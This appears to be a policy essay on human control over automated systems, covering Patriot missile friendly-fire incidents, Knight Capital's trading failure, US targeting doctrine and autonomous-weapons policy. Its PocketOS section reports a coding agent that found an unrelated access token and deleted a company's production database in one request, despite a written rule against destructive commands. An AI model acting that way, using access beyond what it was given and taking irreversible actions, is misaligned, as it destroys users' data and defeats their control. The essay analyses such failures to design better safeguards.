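The Post says the command centre ordered the launch. But *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a news story from the time reposted by NBC News Clone, quotes the official summary as saying that the centre broke procedure by ordering the battery "to launch status". That wording fits Hawley's account better.

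Hawley also disputes Central Command's conclusion that the operators had mistaken the aircraft for a missile. He writes that electromagnetic interference had created a false missile track on the radars. When the interceptor arrived and searched for a missile with its own seeker, it found the F/A-18. If he is right, the agreement between the batteries may have been weak evidence that the missile was real, because the same interference could have misled both.

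False tracks had appeared on Patriot screens before. Another account in the AI Incident Database comes from a man named Riggs, who was in a command post during the war. He recalls officers staring at their screens when a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, ran in shouting "Don't shoot!" The crews on 2 April got no such warning.

After the launch, the only control left was to abort the missiles in flight. White saw them coming and tried to evade them, but his father said they destroyed the aircraft in less than 10 seconds. In that time the director would have had to realise that his order had launched missiles unintentionally, work out that the track was false, and get an abort order to the battery. An Army board of inquiry still decided that there had been enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch, and recommended a reprimand for the director. Hawley calls the board's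 judgement hindsight bias. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Why the crews trusted the system

Hawley studied the shootdowns in 2004 for Major General Michael Vane, the head of the Army's air defence branch. Vane had asked how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He worried about what he called the crews' "absolute trust in automation".

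Hawley traced that trust to the Army. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but the developers didn't fully fix the problem, and the warnings didn't reach the people who trained crews. After 1991 the Army also gave operators less training and staffed its crews with less experienced soldiers. Training consisted largely of rote drills, so a crew could pass every test without ever having to question what the screen showed. The Army's board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained "to such a limited standard". Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even with a person at the controls.

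Hawley had warned about the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. A technical specialist from the Army's investigation later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. This is impressive, but it comes from Hawley's recollection, and he admits that his field is good at predicting what kinds of error will occur but poor at predicting when or how often.

Other investigators put less weight on the operators' psychology. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 IFF had performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield because air defence systems did not share information reliably. Much like Hawley, it also criticised the largely automatic way of operating, which suited heavy missile attacks but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that an earlier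 cause was the way the military buys software, because soldiers usually get to test a system only when it is too late to change the design. In one of Hawley's user tests, an early Patriot interface was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings, but the Army still fielded it.

These explanations are compatible, but they imply different remedies. Better training might have led the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado to question the symbol, but it could not have repaired the aircraft's IFF or delivered the missing communications equipment.

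### Unused control or no control?

One reading is that the crews had control and failed to use it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, and nothing forced them to fire. The tactical director could have asked which mode his batteries were in before giving his order. A later case shows that people can fail to use a veto even when they have time and a warning. In December 2024 the US Navy cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down one of the Navy's own jets. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", but the officer on watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement.

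The other reading is that a veto without time or independent information is not control. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, similarly argues that automation has left operators with a role that is small but extremely hard to perform.

The second reading is much more convincing for the F/A-18. The director thought he still had a decision to make, but under the system's settings his preparation already counted as approval. He had only a few seconds to veto the launch, which he had not intended and would first have had to notice.

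The Tornado is a harder case. The crew could have held fire, and doing so would probably have prevented the shootdown, so they had control by this report's definition. But they had no evidence that would have led them to hold fire. The minute they had met the time condition only if they could recognize that the alarm was false, and everything on the screen suggested it was real.

Holding fire can also lead to deaths. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. A software timing error caused the failure, not a cautious crew, but a missile that gets through because a crew held fire could be just as deadly. Hawley himself accepts that a near-automatic mode is necessary when many ballistic missiles arrive at once, because operators who approved each shot would be too slow.

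Limits set in advance could have avoided much of this dilemma. Narrower criteria, based on the weapons Iraq was known to have, might have kept the Patriot system from classifying the Tornado as a missile. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. Neither measure requires an operator to recognise a mistake within a minute, though a poorly chosen limit could let a real missile through.

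### What changed afterwards

After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. The units launched no more missiles in that campaign. This shows little about whether requiring approval improved decisions, because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for them to intercept. Hawley points out that such engagements often leave too little time to ask for permission. The restriction was still in place when he wrote in 2017.

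The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that Tornados have an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. These measures address the fault in the aircraft, so they would help regardless of how well a missile crew performs.

The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly before the system engages a track (Hawley, *Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011). This restores the check that commanders had tried to create with standby launchers, without relying on an order that can mean either "prepare" or "fire". Weapon Safe doesn't give operators better evidence about the track.

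In 2006 the Army tested a fire coordination centre, along with new software meant to fix problems from the war. The centre was supposed to give a larger team a fuller picture than two people in a van could have. But Hawley reports that friendly-fire incidents similar to those in Iraq were "still all-too-frequent" during the test. He also thought the crews had been badly prepared, so the incidents may have had more to do with their training than with the new design.

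Training has improved less than the equipment. The Army added scenarios based on the 2003 incidents and began teaching operators how to question a classification, but by 2017 it had not substantially lengthened the training. Around 2010 the Pentagon's head of operational testing concluded that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. In 2017 Hawley wrote that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script. Without a comparable error rate from before 2003, we cannot tell from the tests whether crews have become better at catching false tracks.

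## Harm within seconds: a deleted database and a runaway trading system

The Patriot crews had between a few seconds and a minute to stop a bad engagement. Software with access to live systems can leave people even less time. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small software company, with a single request. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because its order system kept trading shares that no customer had asked for. Knight's system was not an AI agent, but in both cases nobody could judge each action before it took effect.

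### What happened at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Crane, gave the first account of the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It hit a credential error while working in a staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them. It decided to fix the error by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company.

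The agent needed an access token to do this, a string of characters that lets a program act on someone's behalf. It found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and says he didn't know it could also delete volumes. The agent sent one request, and nine seconds later PocketOS had lost its production database and the backups that Railway stored on the same volume.

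The deletion happened on Friday 24 April, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. In a post published on Saturday 25 April, Crane wrote that it had happened "yesterday afternoon", and he placed it one day after a Railway announcement of 23 April. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) mistakenly gives the date as "Friday, April 25".

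Railway replied the following week in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written by its engineer Abdelwahab. The two sides agree about the request the agent sent but disagree about some of the circumstances.

| Point | Crane | Railway, according to Abdelwahab |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The token | Every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning all-powerful | Narrower tokens existed, but the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious |
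| The backups | Deleted with the volume; the newest usable copy was three months old | Offsite "disaster backups" survived, but the deletion made backups look unavailable |
| The missing safeguard | The programming interface (API) asked for no confirmation | The API deleted at once, while the dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo |

The data came back on Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, quotes both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as saying that Railway restored it within 30 minutes of the two making contact. Most of the delay came before then. Crane had publicly alerted Cooper within ten minutes of the deletion and was still waiting for an answer 30 hours later. Meanwhile, PocketOS ran on the three-month-old backup. On Saturday, rental companies had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars, and Crane spent the day rebuilding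 bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete, so the main damage was about two days of disruption.

Railway now keeps every deleted volume for 48 hours, including those deleted through the API, and delays deleting backups too. It also promised to make clearer what each token can do.

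### What a person could have done in nine seconds

The time condition fails here even for an attentive watcher. Crane doesn't say exactly when the nine seconds began, but the deletion ran on Railway's servers once the agent had sent its request, so the watcher would have had to stop the agent before then. A watcher who read the command would have seen the word "volumeDelete" and an identifier beginning "3d2c42fb", but couldn't have told from the identifier whether the volume held test data or a company's live records.

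A person with a veto can save some of the data when a deletion is slower. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. If it worked at a steady pace, pressing stop after 55 seconds, as the watcher did in the shared drive example, would have saved nearly half of the files. At PocketOS, a late stop would have saved nothing, because one request deleted everything.

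When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it quoted a written instruction not to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is a tool for tracking versions of code, so the rule did not literally cover deleting a storage volume. The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions against reading this "confession" as understanding, since a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation. The confession is therefore weak evidence of why the agent acted. But the rule clearly relied on the agent to follow it, because nothing outside the agent enforced it.

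### Four safeguards that could have changed the outcome

| Safeguard | Would it have stopped the deletion? | Likely result for PocketOS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval gate | Only if the approver recognised the volume | No harm, or the same harm with a person's approval |
| Narrower token | Yes, if it excluded deletion or the production system | No harm |
| Delayed deletion | No | A short outage |
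| Separate backups | No | A longer outage and the loss of recent changes |

An approval gate would have given someone time to think, but a developer who believed the agent was tidying a test system might well have approved the deletion. Crane wants a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as typing the volume's name or answering a message sent by another channel. Typing the name would at least make the person look at which volume was about to be deleted. But Railway's API also serves scripts that deploy software with nobody present, and a gate on every deletion would leave them waiting. An automated check would avoid the wait, but it too would need information on which volume held live data.

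A token that could only manage domains would have blocked the deletion even if no one had noticed a problem. It is unclear whether Crane could have created one. Abdelwahab lists tokens for a whole account, a workspace, or a single project, which the user can narrow to one environment. These seem to limit where the holder can act, but not which operations the holder can perform there. A token for staging alone would have protected the live database. But if Crane needed to manage domains on the live service, a token for that environment might still have been able to delete its volume. In January, Railway (2026) introduced finer permissions for outside applications, which users approve when they connect one. So Crane was wrong that every token was all-powerful, but his complaint that he couldn't restrict a command-line token by type of operation seems fair.

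A narrow token also protects a system only if the agent cannot find a broader one. The PocketOS agent searched the user's machine for a credential and called Railway's API directly. It could have done the same with Railway's dedicated connection for AI tools available. Abdelwahab writes that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" through that connection because it offers a fixed set of operations, but this is true only if the agent has no other way to reach the API.

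With delayed deletion, PocketOS could probably have been running again within minutes, because Crane noticed the loss quickly. Other companies may take longer to notice, and a 48-hour window that opens on a Friday afternoon closes on Sunday afternoon, before most offices reopen. Railway emails a restoration link when a deletion enters the queue, which helps if someone reads the email before the window closes.

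With separate daily backups, PocketOS would have lost at most a day of bookings instead of three months. Offsite copies rescued the company, although Crane didn't know they existed. Backups must also be out of reach of whatever destroys the original. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes a $124 billion fund whose data Google Cloud deleted. Google's copies in other regions did not prevent the loss, and the fund recovered only because it kept a backup with another company. An update to the article adds that in May 2026 Google Cloud blocked Railway's account, which took Railway offline. A Railway customer whose only backups were with Railway could have been unable to reach them that day.

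### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled its case against the firm with an order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied. According to the order, the failure on 1 August 2012 began with code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

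Knight's router split each customer order into smaller orders and sent them to the market. An old function, Power Peg, had once done this job, using a counter to stop when the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when the order was filled.

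In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. The new code reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On the morning of the launch, the flag started the new code on those seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

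The first warnings came at 8:01 a.m. Before the market opened at 9:30, a Knight system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

After the market opened, the router tried to fill 212 customer orders and made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of other shares it didn't own. The eventual loss was about $10 million per minute of trading.

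Nobody could have vetoed trades one by one at that speed, but 45 minutes was plenty of time to disconnect the router. Senior staff saw a large position building up in one account as soon as the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the trading. The monitoring screen raised no alarms, didn't display the limit, and fell behind when trading was heavy. On average, Knight added about $2.5 million of unwanted positions every second, so an automatic stop at the account's limit could have acted almost immediately.

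Staff instead tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. The account mixed positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where each one came from. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then began running Power Peg as well.

Knight's staff did not need to understand the fault to stop the losses. A standing instruction to disconnect first and diagnose afterwards would have removed most of the "understand" term from the time condition, but the SEC found that Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The emails did not lead to detection because nobody recognised them as warnings. The screen did show people that something was wrong, but remediation then failed.

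### Automated checks before an order leaves

The SEC already had a rule against this kind of failure, and Knight had been subject to it for about a year. The market access rule, adopted in November 2010, covers brokers who can send orders directly to an exchange. LegalFix reproduces the text in *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access*. Brokers must have controls that reject orders that would push the broker or a customer over a preset credit or capital threshold. They must also reject orders that look erroneous because of their price or size, or because they seem to duplicate earlier ones.

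A rejected order never reaches the market, so nobody has to react in time to stop it. People set the thresholds, receive immediate reports of completed trades, and review the whole system at least once a year. The chief executive also certifies it annually. Under the rule, machines therefore exercise split-second control, while people choose the limits and provide oversight.

Checking each order separately would probably not have saved Knight, because a small order for ordinary shares looks normal by itself. The rule also requires checks on totals and on orders over a short period. As an example of a missing control, the SEC cited a comparison of the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Since 212 orders went in and millions came out, even a crude comparison would have caught the fault. An agent's individual steps can also look harmless, so a limit on how many files it may delete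 in an hour can catch a problem that a check on each file would miss.

The rule puts these controls under the "direct and exclusive control" of the broker. Customers can trade through a broker's connection, and a customer that could raise its own threshold would in effect have none. A broker may hand some regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the final client better, but it must keep control of the financial thresholds and remains responsible for the whole system. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, published by the body that supervises American brokers, lists mistakes firms make, such as letting a trading venue set their thresholds or relying on a vendor's tool without understanding how it works.

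PocketOS had no comparable separation. The ban on destructive commands was in the agent's instructions, so the same agent that might break the rule also interpreted it. Crane argues that enforcement belongs in the API and the token system. An agent's limits then need an owner, as a broker's thresholds do, and the agent should hold no credential that lets it raise its own limits.

The rule did not make Knight safe. Knight's reviewers listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Because of a drafting error, the certificate signed by the chief executive stated only that Knight had "processes" for complying. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

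### Preventing an action and undoing it

Abdelwahab describes Railway's approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". This works for storage because Railway can keep a volume after a customer has asked to delete it. Knight could not restore its old position from a copy, because other firms now owned the shares it had sold. It had to close its new positions at a loss. Its orders had also moved prices for everyone else. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

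An action is easiest to undo when its effects stay inside a system that one party runs. Once an agent has sent an email, published private records or completed a trade, undoing the action depends on other people and may be impossible. For such actions, a company has to rely on prevention, through a gate or a limit set in advance.

Where undoing is possible, it has an advantage over prevention, because nobody has to recognise the action as bad beforehand. A 48-hour delay protects against deletions that looked sensible as well as those that looked reckless, and scripts can keep running in the meantime. But the safeguard depends on oversight, because someone has to notice the mistake before the delay ends. Undoing a deletion also doesn't reverse the interruption it caused. PocketOS's data had a time to harm of days, since offsite copies existed, but its customers began losing access to their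 bookings within seconds. Restoring the data could not help a rental company that had already faced customers on Saturday morning without their reservations. A live database justifies both a credential that cannot delete it and a delay in case that credential has broader permissions than anyone thought.

### Gaps in preset limits

Knight had a price limit that stopped orders priced more than 9.5% away from the best price in the market, but it didn't apply to orders that arrived before the open, such as the 212 that Power Peg mishandled. It also couldn't stop a large number of orders at ordinary prices. Whoever wrote it seems to have meant it to catch mistyped prices rather than a program that kept sending orders.

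People can also foresee a harm without preventing it. Some months before the PocketOS deletion, a Railway customer worried about accidentally wiping a volume on a live system and asked on the company's forum how to protect the backups (tlonny, *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*). On 13 April 2026, 11 days before the incident, another customer deleted the wrong production volume through the same API. A Railway employee replied in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) that the API bypassed the 48-hour safeguard and deleted volumes immediately, as documented. Cooper later called the route the agent used a "legacy endpoint". Like Power Peg, it was an old path that still worked but lacked the protection people expected.

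To keep its limits current, a firm has to look for related gaps after each failure. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live price quotes. It changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but didn't consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. The SEC criticised Knight for guarding only against an exact repeat. FINRA's examiners have since found brokers that exclude whole types of order from their price checks, a gap similar to the one in Knight's own limit.

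Railway closed the gap that the PocketOS agent used, but others remain. In May 2026 a customer replaced a database volume by accident. According to the reply in *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026), the 48-hour grace period applied to deleted volumes but not to wiped ones. Another customer, docrocket-mad, lost live data to a command inside the database that deletes a whole group of tables. The volume was intact, so the grace period did not apply, and Railway's safeguards did not cover the loss. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad, who had read about the PocketOS rescue and expected the same help, wrote that the blog post had arguably given the impression that Railway "protects against more than it does".

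## Human judgment in military targeting

An air strike cannot be undone, unlike the deletion of a Railway volume, which the company can keep for 48 hours afterward. Armed forces therefore exercise most human judgment before launch, sometimes months before. Under US doctrine, many people work on a target before anyone fires at it, and US policy on autonomous weapons calls for human "judgment" rather than "control". Early judgment protects people only if the strike still follows it.

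### From objective to damage report

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) describes how American forces choose and attack targets. Commanders must follow it unless they judge that exceptional circumstances require otherwise. It divides targeting into six phases, which can overlap and repeat.

Suppose a commander wants to stop an enemy's tanks from moving. Analysts work out which parts of the fuel supply matter most. They open an electronic folder on one depot and use it to collect evidence of what the depot is and does. A board checks that striking the depot would comply with the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Specialists pick a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians. The commander approves a list of targets that includes the depot, a unit carries out the strike, and analysts study the damage.

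| Phase | What people decide | Property |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Objectives and guidance | The commander sets priorities, restrictions and the standard for identifying targets | Involvement, and control where a restriction binds later phases |
| 2. Target development | Analysts build the case, and a board validates the target or turns it down | Control, through an approval gate |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Specialists match weapons to targets and estimate civilian harm | Involvement |
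| 4. Commander's decision | The commander approves, amends or rejects the list | Control, through an approval gate |
| 5. Planning and execution | Units confirm the target and can change or cancel the mission | Control, for as long as they can still stop the weapon |
| 6. Combat assessment | Analysts examine the results and may recommend another strike | Oversight |

The commander's approval in phase 4 is a weaker check than it looks in a table. The commander approves a whole list, usually after a briefing that summarises the plan. She can remove the depot from the list, but she is unlikely to discover from a summary that it is really a dairy. Catching that error depends on the analysts who built the target folder and the board that validated it.

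Intelligence agencies can give a second opinion, called vetting, on targets that are easy to misidentify or that civilians also use. Vetting is optional because the agencies could not handle a request for every target. The commander keeps the authority to strike even if the agencies have doubts, so they review targets but do not control the decision to strike.

A separate no-strike list names places that the law of war or the rules of engagement protect, such as hospitals and schools. The list sets a limit in advance, and staff are supposed to update it continuously. It doesn't protect a building that has become a school until someone records the change.

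The doctrine also forbids commanders from deciding on civilian harm by numbers alone. When the expected harm passes a threshold set for the region, the decision goes to the defence secretary or the president. The estimate of harm therefore determines who decides, and if it wrongly shows a building as empty, the case may not reach them.

### Checking again before the strike

After a target is approved in phase 4, staff are supposed to check it again in phase 5. They ask whether it still serves the objective, whether they have located it accurately, and whether the situation has changed. Under the doctrine, commanders should also give intelligence agencies another chance to raise concerns, especially if considerable time has passed since validation.

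These checks matter because a correct judgment can go out of date. Suppose analysts correctly validate 1,000 military buildings, and each year 1% of those still in military use pass to civilians. After five years, about 49 target folders are wrong. Rereading the folders will not reveal which ones, but a check against recent images that catches 90% of the changes would leave about five wrong.

The time available for such a check varies. Deliberate targeting covers targets that planners know about beforehand, while dynamic targeting covers those that appear or become reachable during current operations, typically within the same 24 hours. In dynamic targeting, staff find the target, fix its location, track it, decide how to attack, attack it and assess the result. The general standards of evidence stay the same, but the Joint Chiefs accept that these targets may be examined in less detail.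 A single aircraft with both sensors and weapons can sometimes do everything up to the attack, with a much shorter approval process.

For the most urgent targets, such as a mobile missile launcher about to fire, the advice is to make as many decisions as possible in advance. The commander defines which targets qualify and how much risk to civilians is acceptable, so that the officer on the scene can act quickly. This is sensible when there are only minutes to act, but it means the commander weighs the risk before anyone knows who will be near the launcher.

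### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Joint doctrine covers targeting in general, and the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets policy for weapons that make some of the targeting choices themselves. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks, but naming a model of tank is not enough, because the weapon would then choose which tanks to hit.

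Both kinds of weapon must be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Like Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, this rule covers what the design must allow people to do. A separate paragraph requires the people who authorise or operate the weapon to act with appropriate care and within the law.

The directive does not define "appropriate". CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the phrase had survived the 2023 revision unchanged and had been central to the American position at the United Nations. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revision for missing the chance to clarify it. A vague standard can be defended on practical grounds, since a missile interceptor and a slow underwater drone leave people very different amounts of time to decide. But it also lets an official call almost any arrangement appropriate.

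Some less famous clauses are more demanding. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that match the operator's intentions, or else stop or ask the operator for further input. This limit is set in advance and becomes an approval gate when the weapon reaches it. The definition of autonomous weapons that a person supervises includes the ability to intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This resembles the time condition that the watcher of the shared drive failed to meet.

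Many people think that the directive bans certain weapons. It doesn't, as a commentary in Lawfare explains, but it does require extra scrutiny for some of them. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. At the second review they have to verify, among other things, that:

- training, procedures and screens have been shown to let people exercise appropriate judgment
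- testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy interference
- engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour
- staff have a way to notice changes in its surroundings, data or use that could make it fail
- lawyers have completed a legal review

The three officials can block a type of weapon, but once they approve it, they have no say over individual shots.

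The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attacks are exempt if they fire at equipment and not at people. Patriot in its automatic mode would probably qualify for this exemption, although the shootdowns of 2003 showed that an operator's veto can provide little protection in that setting. Exempt weapons are still subject to other acquisition and testing rules.

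Outsiders cannot easily tell how often the senior review has mattered. In 2019, a spokesperson told the trade publication Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. In 2023, the Pentagon would not comment on the review of any particular system, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*.

For AI, the directive's most important exclusion is probably the one for systems that are not weapons. Software that recommends targets to an officer does not fire anything, so on a plain reading it is exempt from the senior review, even if the officer accepts every recommendation.

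### Why American officials prefer "judgment"

In a working paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons in August 2018, American diplomats explained why they chose the word "judgment" over "control". They argued that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve every strike has control over the weapon but exercises hardly any judgment, and that automation can help a weapon do what its commander intended. The Congressional Research Service, which advises American legislators, reads the standard similarly. It says people must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but need not control it manually.

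The point about the button is right, as Anthropic's testers showed, but judgment can just as easily exist without control. Suppose a commander studies the evidence and launches a weapon that will search a valley for an hour. After 20 minutes a column of refugees enters the valley, and she cannot call the weapon back. Her judgment was sound when she made it, but it does not protect the refugees. A shorter search or a smaller area would help them more, which is why the limits on time and area protect people more than the directive's best-known phrase does.

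### The case for meaningful human control

The rival standard is "meaningful human control". Article 36, a British campaign group, popularised the term from 2013. It wanted humans to have such control over individual attacks, not just to approve a type of weapon or a campaign as a whole.

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the kind of target and on the area, duration, scale and situation of use, together with human supervision and the ability to intervene in time. Much of this control comes from limits set in advance rather than from live supervision.

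In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The second, tracing, requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and recognizes that others may rightly hold them responsible.

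Neither condition requires a person to be operating the weapon when it strikes. A weapon that breaks off its attack when an ambulance enters the target area tracks a reason its commander cares about, even if nobody is watching. If it attacks anyway, it fails the tracking condition, no matter how many officers signed the order. The two conditions are useful because they separate preventing a bad strike from finding someone to answer for it, but they are harder to use as a test. An inspector would have to decide which reasons are relevant and then find out how the weapon behaves in situations nobody has tested.

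The usual complaint about "meaningful human control" is that it is vague. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish, of Britain's defence laboratory, report that several states consider the term too ambiguous for making law. They collected the alternatives and found five adjectives, including "sufficient" and "substantive", and nine nouns, including "supervision" and "agency", which combine into 45 possible standards. Britain's policy opposes weapons without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". "Involvement" is the loosest of the nouns, and the adjectives are there to narrow it.

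A NATO research team broke control into six parts, each a matter of degree. The person must be free to choose among the available actions, be able to change what the system does, and have time to decide. They must also understand the situation, understand the system, and be able to predict how it will behave. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would score worst on understanding the situation.

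Boardman and McNeish accept that control set beforehand may be the only option when live supervision is impossible, for instance because an enemy is jamming communications, but they add that it must allow for possible moral and legal complications. They also discuss "nominal human control", in which a person is present mainly to satisfy a policy and lacks the time, understanding or power to affect the outcome. Such a person can serve as a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame as a car's bumper absorbs a collision.

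The UN talks take place in Geneva under a treaty on conventional weapons, and states decide by consensus. By 2025 the chair's draft had combined the two competing terms in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The expert group was due to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026, and Secretary-General António Guterres had urged states to conclude a binding treaty by that year. Combining the terms makes agreement easier, but it lets states that care only about judgment interpret the text differently from states that care about stopping an attack. Limits on time, area and type of target would leave less room for conflicting interpretations.

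### The order to rewrite the directive

The American standard is under revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required yearly reviews afterwards. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes the directive as central to an argument in Washington about whether the government has adequate safeguards for AI-assisted bombing. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions over starting afresh.

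The memorandum requires military AI to be "controllable", but its definition of the word is closer to oversight than to control. Controllability means being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". The definition doesn't require the correction to come before the damage, so a unit that studies a mistaken strike the next morning and repairs the software would satisfy it.

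*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a stricter draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but would also require that people be able to supervise a system, end its operation and take manual control if it fails. The military would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a central register would list failures and near misses. The draft would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

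The draft would put the existing review into law, so the Pentagon could no longer change it alone. But its testing requirements depend on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the Pentagon had asked to cut by two-thirds. The House version left more to the Pentagon, and Liang was unsure the Senate's rules would become law.

### What AI companies may refuse

A supplier can also set limits in advance by refusing certain uses in its contract. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then took what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company.

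Anthropic's safeguards prohibited specific uses, and the Pentagon could not have removed those prohibitions without the company's agreement. An "any lawful use" contract would permit whatever the law permits. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not a statute, so a contract that refers only to the law may not require even "appropriate" human judgment. If the contract also refers to department policy, its protection changes whenever the department changes the policy.

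NSPM-11 went further in June by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system the military relies on, disable it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum also orders an end to contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the policy, with exceptions of up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) describes this order slightly more broadly, as applying to companies that want to limit government use.

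The government has a serious reason to remove a supplier's power to refuse. Soldiers could die if a supplier switched off a system during a battle, and voters did not choose the supplier. But a company's refusal works even when nobody notices a bad target in time, and few of the other safeguards do. The memorandum removes this safeguard and keeps commanders accountable, but it does not add a requirement that a person approve each strike.

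### The strike on the school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that combines intelligence and helps staff identify and process targets. Newsweek reported in November, in "How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI", that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

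The figure of 1,000 targets in a day shows how much work the system helped to process, but not how carefully anyone checked the school. Each target may have received much more time than the roughly 86 seconds that dividing a day by 1,000 gives, because many teams work at the same time and analysts may have prepared targets long before the war. A hundred teams could each have handled ten targets that day and spent two hours on each one.

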